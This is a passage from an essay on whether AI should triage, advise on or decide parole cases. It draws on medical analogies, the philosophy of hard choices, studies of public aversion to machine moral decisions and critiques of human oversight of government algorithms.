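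Utah chose acne partly because it is common and "comparatively low risk", according to Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI policy office (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The most likely side effects of treatment are redness, dryness and peeling. A patient who gets the wrong cream can stop using it and message a doctor, so a delayed check can still do some good, though it would help much less after a parole refusal.

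### What carries over to parole

Doctors and patients broadly agree that breast screening should find dangerous cancers early without alarming healthy women. If a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, her doctors will often discover the cancer within a few years, so researchers can count such mistakes whether or not AI was involved. Parole boards disagree about their aims, and they never learn how the people they refuse would have behaved if released.

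Medicine doesn't always have these advantages. Transplant staff must balance the risk of wasting a kidney against fairness to people on the waiting list, and no experiment can determine the right balance. But the kidney researchers could at least look up whether each kidney in their data had been accepted early.

The deferral rule must change if members of a parole board use different cost ratios. Suppose some members have a threshold of 20% and others 9%. If an applicant's risk interval is 10% to 15%, every member will find the case clear, but they will disagree about the answer. Software should therefore act only if the interval lies entirely below 9% or entirely above 20%. If the interval for Thomas were 2% to 5%, he would be a clear release under both thresholds. But where the law also lets a board consider the seriousness of the crime, as in Montana, a risk forecast alone isn't enough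 to identify the easy cases.

A board could use triage to speed up clear releases or to refuse people without a hearing. In this invented example, the board speeds up release for 200 people, refuses 200 without a hearing, and accepts a ratio of 10:1.

| | Released without a full hearing | Refused without a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast risk | 3% | 40% |
| People who would reoffend if released | 6 | 80 |
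| People who would not | 194 | 120 |
| Expected cost of the board's choice | 60 | 120 |
| Expected cost of the opposite choice | 194 | 800 |

Both policies make sense if the forecasts are right. If the true risk in the first group is 10%, about 20 people will reoffend instead of six, and the board will find out. If the true risk in the second group is 8%, the board will keep 184 people in prison needlessly instead of 120, but its records will be the same as if the forecast were right.

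Refusing people without a hearing would give parole panels fewer chances to notice their own mistakes, even if they would have refused the same people after a hearing. California's panels, for example, release hardly anyone rated high-risk, so skipping those hearings would save a lot of time and change few outcomes. But the low release rate doesn't establish how dangerous these applicants are. Panels may share a mistaken habit, as surgeons may have done with injured kidneys.

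Faster releases have drawbacks too. Past victims could lose the chance to address the panel, and automatically releasing everyone rated low-risk would free many people whom California's panels now refuse. A board could follow the MASAI model more closely by having one commissioner, instead of a full panel, read the files that look clear. It could also send a random tenth of those files to a full hearing to learn what the shorter process misses.

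Sorting cases can decide some of them. Suppose 100 people apply for parole each month, the board can hear 80, and software schedules the lowest-risk applicants first, leaving 20 people unheard after the first month. If the next 100 applicants include 80 with lower risk scores, the same 20 miss out again, and this could go on until their sentences end. The board would never have refused them, so they would have no written reasons and no decision to challenge. Guaranteeing a hearing within six months would prevent this, but the board would need to hold more hearings or make some lower-risk applicants wait.

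## Do the arguments for leaving the decision to a person hold?

When a parole board uses AI only for triage or advice, people still make the final decision. Supporters of this arrangement argue that some choices can't be calculated, that justice requires attention to facts nobody foresaw, that someone must answer for the result, and that the public won't accept a machine's judgement. These arguments depend partly on the current weaknesses of AI systems, but parts of them would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

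### Choices with no best option

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang rejects three common explanations of why some choices are hard: that we don't know enough, that the values have no common unit, and that the options can't be compared. She thinks a choice is hard when the options are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

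A small improvement shows how parity differs from equality. Suppose a panel has weighed everything about Thomas and thinks neither release nor refusal is better. The hostel then offers him a slightly better job scheme. The panel agrees that release is now a little better than it was, but still doesn't think it is better than refusal. If the two options had been equal, the improvement would have made release the better one, so they were not equal. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it gives each option a total. Either one total is higher or they tie, and any increase in one total breaks a tie.

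Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that a machine may in effect flip a coin when it faces uncertainty, a vague concept or options that can't be compared. When options are on a par, she thinks nothing about them makes a coin toss acceptable, and that people should commit to one instead. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives her example of choosing a partner. Harry is on a par with Tom and Dick until you commit to him, and your commitment makes him the best person for you to spend your life with. In the same way, a panel might commit to giving people like Thomas a second chance, and so create a reason to release him that wasn't in the file.

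Chang told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that forcing a ranking on such options distorts people's values, and that acting on the ranking at scale makes AI pursue something other than what people care about. She wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them over to people. *The Parity Model* (Oxford Faculty of Law) describes an app her team is building to do this for personal decisions. The app identifies whether a choice is hard, takes the user through the values at stake and asks what the user is willing to commit to.

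Chang opposes a general rule that AI may only advise, partly because she doubts that any government could enforce it and partly because banks and social media companies already let software decide. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, a commentary that draws on her work, argues that whether to leave a choice to AI depends on how the choice is structured and which values it involves, rather than on the stakes. For example, whether to parole an applicant who promises to kill his former wife is a high-stakes decision but not a hard one. Checking is more worthwhile when the stakes are high, but a high-stakes choice can still be possible to calculate.

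Refusing Thomas parole because of a 3% risk doesn't prove that a board member had a ratio between these values in mind. The member acts as if a harmful release were more than 32 times as bad as a needless refusal, so the obvious reply to Chang is that boards already trade these values against each other without saying so, and that writing the ratio down would only make the trade visible. But if the options were on a par, a colleague could have released Thomas with equally good reason. The ratios inferred from the two decisions would contradict each other although neither member had made a mistake, and a formula fitted to both would contain a ratio that neither held.

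Chang's account is also difficult to apply to parole boards, because the people in her examples commit themselves, while a panel's commitment binds the prisoner. If one panel commits to mercy and another to caution, two similar prisoners will get different results for reasons they couldn't influence. A public body has to make most of its commitments in advance, in a law or a published policy, which an official or a machine could then apply. Some experts seem to prefer this arrangement. Keswani and colleagues describe research by Tong and colleagues in which kidney specialists gave priority to patients' health and wanted policymakers to handle the social side of allocation.

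People can also drift into a choice without committing to anything, as Chang acknowledges. If any of the recent fall in California's grant rate came from a change in values rather than in the applicants, that change looks more like drift than commitment. Leaving a hard choice to people lets them commit but doesn't ensure that they will.

### Facts that no rule foresaw

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends human judgement on the ground of individual justice, the principle that an official should assess each case on its own merits, not by generalising from earlier cases. An applicant with three disciplinary offences on his record might tell the panel that he committed all three by refusing to leave his cell on days when a gang had ordered him to take part in an attack. A points table would still count three offences, but a commissioner who believed him might count them in his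 favour, even if nobody had made such a claim before.

Manchanda and colleagues make a related argument against replacing judges with algorithms. They think people must remain available when an algorithm is wrong, a case has extenuating circumstances, or the data about someone are incorrect. They note that such data errors should be rare but that criminal justice records are full of them.

Officials don't always use this freedom. The Houston magistrates seemed to decide most cases on a few recorded facts, and their decisions seemed to depend partly on which magistrate was on duty. Officials also generalise. A commissioner who thinks a nearly blind man in a wheelchair is unlikely to rob anyone is relying on what she knows about other people with those disabilities. But she can start to consider blindness when she first meets it, whereas a points table can take it into account only if the designer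 included it in advance.

A commissioner who can recognize unusual facts may still make more errors than a fixed rule if the same commissioner is inconsistent in ordinary cases. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, five have an unusual fact that should change the result. A fixed rule decides the other 95 correctly and gets these five wrong. A panel gets the five right but decides 10% of the other 95 wrongly, so it makes more errors overall.

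| Who decides | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| The rule, in every case | 5 |
| The panel, in every case | 9.5 |
| The rule, unless an applicant claims an unusual fact | 1.5 |

The last row assumes that 20 people ask for a panel, including all five who have something unusual to report. The results would be worse if some of the five didn't know that this information mattered, or couldn't explain it. Prisoners with little education or no lawyer are the most likely to have these problems.

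Language models weaken Binns's argument, because they can read a letter about the gang and take it into account. They still handle such cases poorly. The models that Katz and Zamir tested did not balance rules against justice as people do. A better model might, but someone would still have to decide whether a new kind of fact should count. Suppose a prisoner donates a kidney to a stranger. One panel might see this as evidence of reform and another as irrelevant to whether he is dangerous. Whoever decides first in effect sets a rule for later applicants, and a software company doesn't gain the right to set that rule by accurately predicting what that person would decide.

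### Being heard, and getting an answer

A parole hearing also matters for how the board treats the applicant. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes two influential versions of this idea. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that a court gives people a special part in the decision by letting them present evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. If Fuller is right and a machine can't respond to reasons, it can't really judge a case.

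Psychologists who study fair procedures have found that people value the chance to speak because it may change the result and because it acknowledges them as members of the community. They can therefore see a process as fair even when their words have little influence, provided they feel that someone listened. Being given reasons for the decision also matters, mostly to the people it goes against.

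The state could provide much of this even if a machine made the decision. It could show applicants the facts the software used, let them correct mistakes, run the case again and allow an appeal to a person. With a simple points table, an applicant could see which item had led to the refusal. Human decision-makers don't always offer as much. In *Rodriguez v. Massachusetts Parole Board*, the board wouldn't tell the prisoner why a tool had rated him high-risk. Language models also respond to arguments, in that good advocacy changes their answers, perhaps too easily.

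A real right of appeal would use up much of the time that automation saved. California's panels refused parole in 2,626 hearings in 2025, about three-quarters of those they completed. If software had made the same decisions and everyone it refused had appealed, the board would still have had to hold those 2,626 hearings. If most people didn't appeal because the process was confusing, the board would save time, but the people least able to defend themselves would go without a hearing.

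Accountability is harder to build into software. A court can question a commissioner's reasons, and a governor can remove her. Nobody can punish software, though the people who chose it, set its threshold and maintain it can still answer for their work. This could improve accountability for general policy, because voters can judge a legislature on a published cost ratio more easily than on hundreds of separate refusals.

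Responsibility for individual mistakes is harder to assign. If the software refuses parole to the man who defied the gang, the legislator can say she never saw his case, and the developer can say the program followed the law. The state has to give someone the duty to look at his case and the power to change the result. A signature alone isn't enough. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system despite having had little control over it.

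Holding officials accountable for their decisions can also make those decisions worse if the officials fear a backlash against releases, as California's commissioners have reason to. Boards need people who answer for their reasons as well as for the outcomes that newspapers report.

### What people are willing to accept

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, provides the best-known evidence on public attitudes. In each of its main experiments, some participants read about a machine making a decision and others read about a person or committee making it. Both groups then rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide, from 1 to 5. Each row below comes from a separate experiment with roughly 210 to 240 people from the United States and Canada.

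| Decision | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to grant parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |

People objected to the machine even when its decision turned out well. They saw it as less able to think than a person and almost unable to feel, and these perceptions statistically accounted for part of their objection.

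The wording of the parole comparison favoured the committee. Participants read that the committee included legal and mental health experts and community representatives, and that the machine was a supercomputer government agencies used for calculations, estimates and decisions. The description also emphasised remorse and victims' emotional testimony. Describing the machine's record on parole might have narrowed the gap.

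Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce the aversion. They asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Four chose the machine, 32 a doctor, and 64 a doctor advised by the machine. This result supports limiting AI to advice, but the researchers urge caution about the study. It was small and covered one medical case, and almost a third of participants didn't want the machine involved even as an adviser. In another study, the researchers gave the machine an expressive voice and had it claim to have emotions, but this made no significant difference to how acceptable people found it.

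Evidence of accuracy had a large effect, but only when participants could compare the doctor with the machine. If both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the machine. If the machine's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. When participants rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference. A parole board couldn't easily compare its success rate with a machine's, because nobody knows how often the board's refusals are correct.

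Newer research suggests that people still distrust AI when it only advises. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*) found that people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to accept harm to some for a greater total benefit, and distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. Shryock's medical trade magazine report, *People are skeptical of AI’s role in moral decision-making, study finds*, adds that participants preferred human advisers even when the advice was identical. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, the researchers say that trust depends on the kind of moral reasoning as well as on accuracy. A parole threshold set by comparing the harm of wrongly releasing someone with the harm of wrongly holding them is fairly pure utilitarian reasoning,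 so the public might distrust it whoever applied it.

Chen and colleagues tested how fair people think AI judges are. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about a man who lost a dispute over a damaged camera, was denied bail on a drug charge or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how each factor affected the result. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case. The table shows how much each feature changed the fairness rating, which ran from 1 to 7.

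| Feature | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides, not a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can trace how the decision was made | +0.31 | +0.30 |

If these effects simply add together, people consider an AI judge who holds a hearing and makes a traceable decision about as fair as a human judge who does neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It offers little to an applicant in California, who already gets a hearing in front of people. If a machine held that hearing instead, the gap in perceived fairness would remain.

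The researchers thought people might object more to an AI judge in sentencing, where the judge has to assess blame, than in the camera dispute, but the gap was not significantly larger. In the bail case, they estimated that doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it wouldn't understand John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the feeling that he had no voice for only 2%. These estimates depend on assumptions the researchers themselves call strong. The participants were also reading about someone else's bad luck, and a person facing years in prison may care more about having a human listen.

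Opinion surveys can't show that a procedure is just, because people may accept an unfair one or reject a fair one. But public opinion still matters, because people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. A parole system that the public saw as illegitimate could therefore do harm even if its decisions were good.

### The case for a machine decision

The strongest reason to automate is that human decisions vary. If a defendant's freedom depends on which magistrate is on duty, part of the decision has nothing to do with the defendant. A program gives the same answer to the same file. It also makes discrimination easier to detect.

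In 2020, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered whether people need a right to a human decision to get accurate decisions, to take part and receive reasons, to have their cases treated individually, or to prevent harm to others. He concluded that none of these grounds supports a general right. Chen and colleagues quote him as saying that human judicial discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect privacy and equality.

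Under such a right, a prisoner could object that a tool put his risk of reoffending at 30% when only 15% of people with similar records reoffend. If he won, the correction would help everyone whose score had the same error, whereas a successful appeal against a panel's decision usually helps only the person who appealed.

Huq's right is hard to apply to parole. Because of selective labels, a court couldn't check the forecasts for most of the people the board refused, who need the right most. A calibrated forecast also doesn't settle how much risk is too much or whether punishment should count, so two states could both respect the right and treat Thomas differently. The right fits bail better, where judges release more people and have fewer aims. A board can also get consistency without automating. The federal grid of the 1970s limited panels' discretion but let them depart from the grid if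 they stated their reasons.

### When a human check fails

Ben Green, a co-author of the bail and loan experiment described earlier, disputes the idea that machine advice offers a compromise between Huq's position and those of Binns and Chang, with the machine supplying consistency and the person judgement. In 2022 he reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and found two flaws.

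The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and often override it when it is right. In an invented example, a tool wrongly rates 20 of 100 safe applicants as dangerous. Commissioners catch a quarter of these mistakes, which leaves 15. They also refuse a tenth of the 80 whom the tool rated correctly, which adds eight. The board now wrongly refuses 23 safe people, three more than if it had followed the tool. The commissioners might also stop some dangerous releases, so the overall result depends on how heavily those count against wrongful refusals, but their review hasn't protected safe applicants as it was supposed to.

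Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed tools seem legitimate. An agency that can't defend a tool's accuracy can answer that a person always makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. The limits in *Loomis* and the EU's oversight rules are both open to this objection, because a court or agency could comply with them on paper without the human check changing any decision.

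This objection applies to algorithms that assist officials as much as to those that replace them, but Green doesn't conclude that machines should decide alone. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. The bail research suggests that such evidence would sometimes exist, since a minority of judges improved on an algorithm by overriding it, but an agency can't assume that its own officials would do the same.

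### Ability and authority

Suppose engineers build a system that reads Thomas's whole file, questions him at length, and forecasts his behaviour as well as anyone could. It also predicts, with 99% accuracy, what a panel would decide after careful discussion. The table shows which parts of each argument such a system would answer and which it wouldn't.

| Argument | What better systems would weaken | What would remain |
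|---|---|---|
| Some options are on a par | Doubts that a machine can recognise a hard choice | Who may commit the public to one value over another |
| Justice needs openness to new facts | Doubts that a machine can find and use them | Who may decide that a new kind of fact counts |
| Someone must listen, answer and correct | Poor explanations and missed arguments | Who has the duty and the power to change a wrong result |
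| People reject machine decisions | Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness | Any objection to being judged by a machine at all |

Most of the public's resistance may belong in the middle column, judging by the 72% who chose the more accurate machine and by what Chen and colleagues found about accuracy. Binns's argument is divided more evenly. Chang's belongs mostly in the right column. According to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she accepts that machines can predict how we would commit, but holds that human and machine values will drift apart unless people actually commit.

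Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) go further and argue that fully autonomous robots couldn't make the commitment even if we asked them to, because they lack the power Chang describes to create a reason by an act of will. That may be wrong about some future machine, but even then the commitment would be the machine's own, and the public would need a reason to be bound by it.

None of this shows that a person must decide every case. Legislatures already delegate decisions to unelected commissioners, and they could delegate some to software on similar terms, with published weights, a way to reach someone who can make an exception, and the power to withdraw the authority. But after ten years without hearings, a state would have few people left who knew how to run one, so it might be unable to use its legal power to withdraw the delegation.
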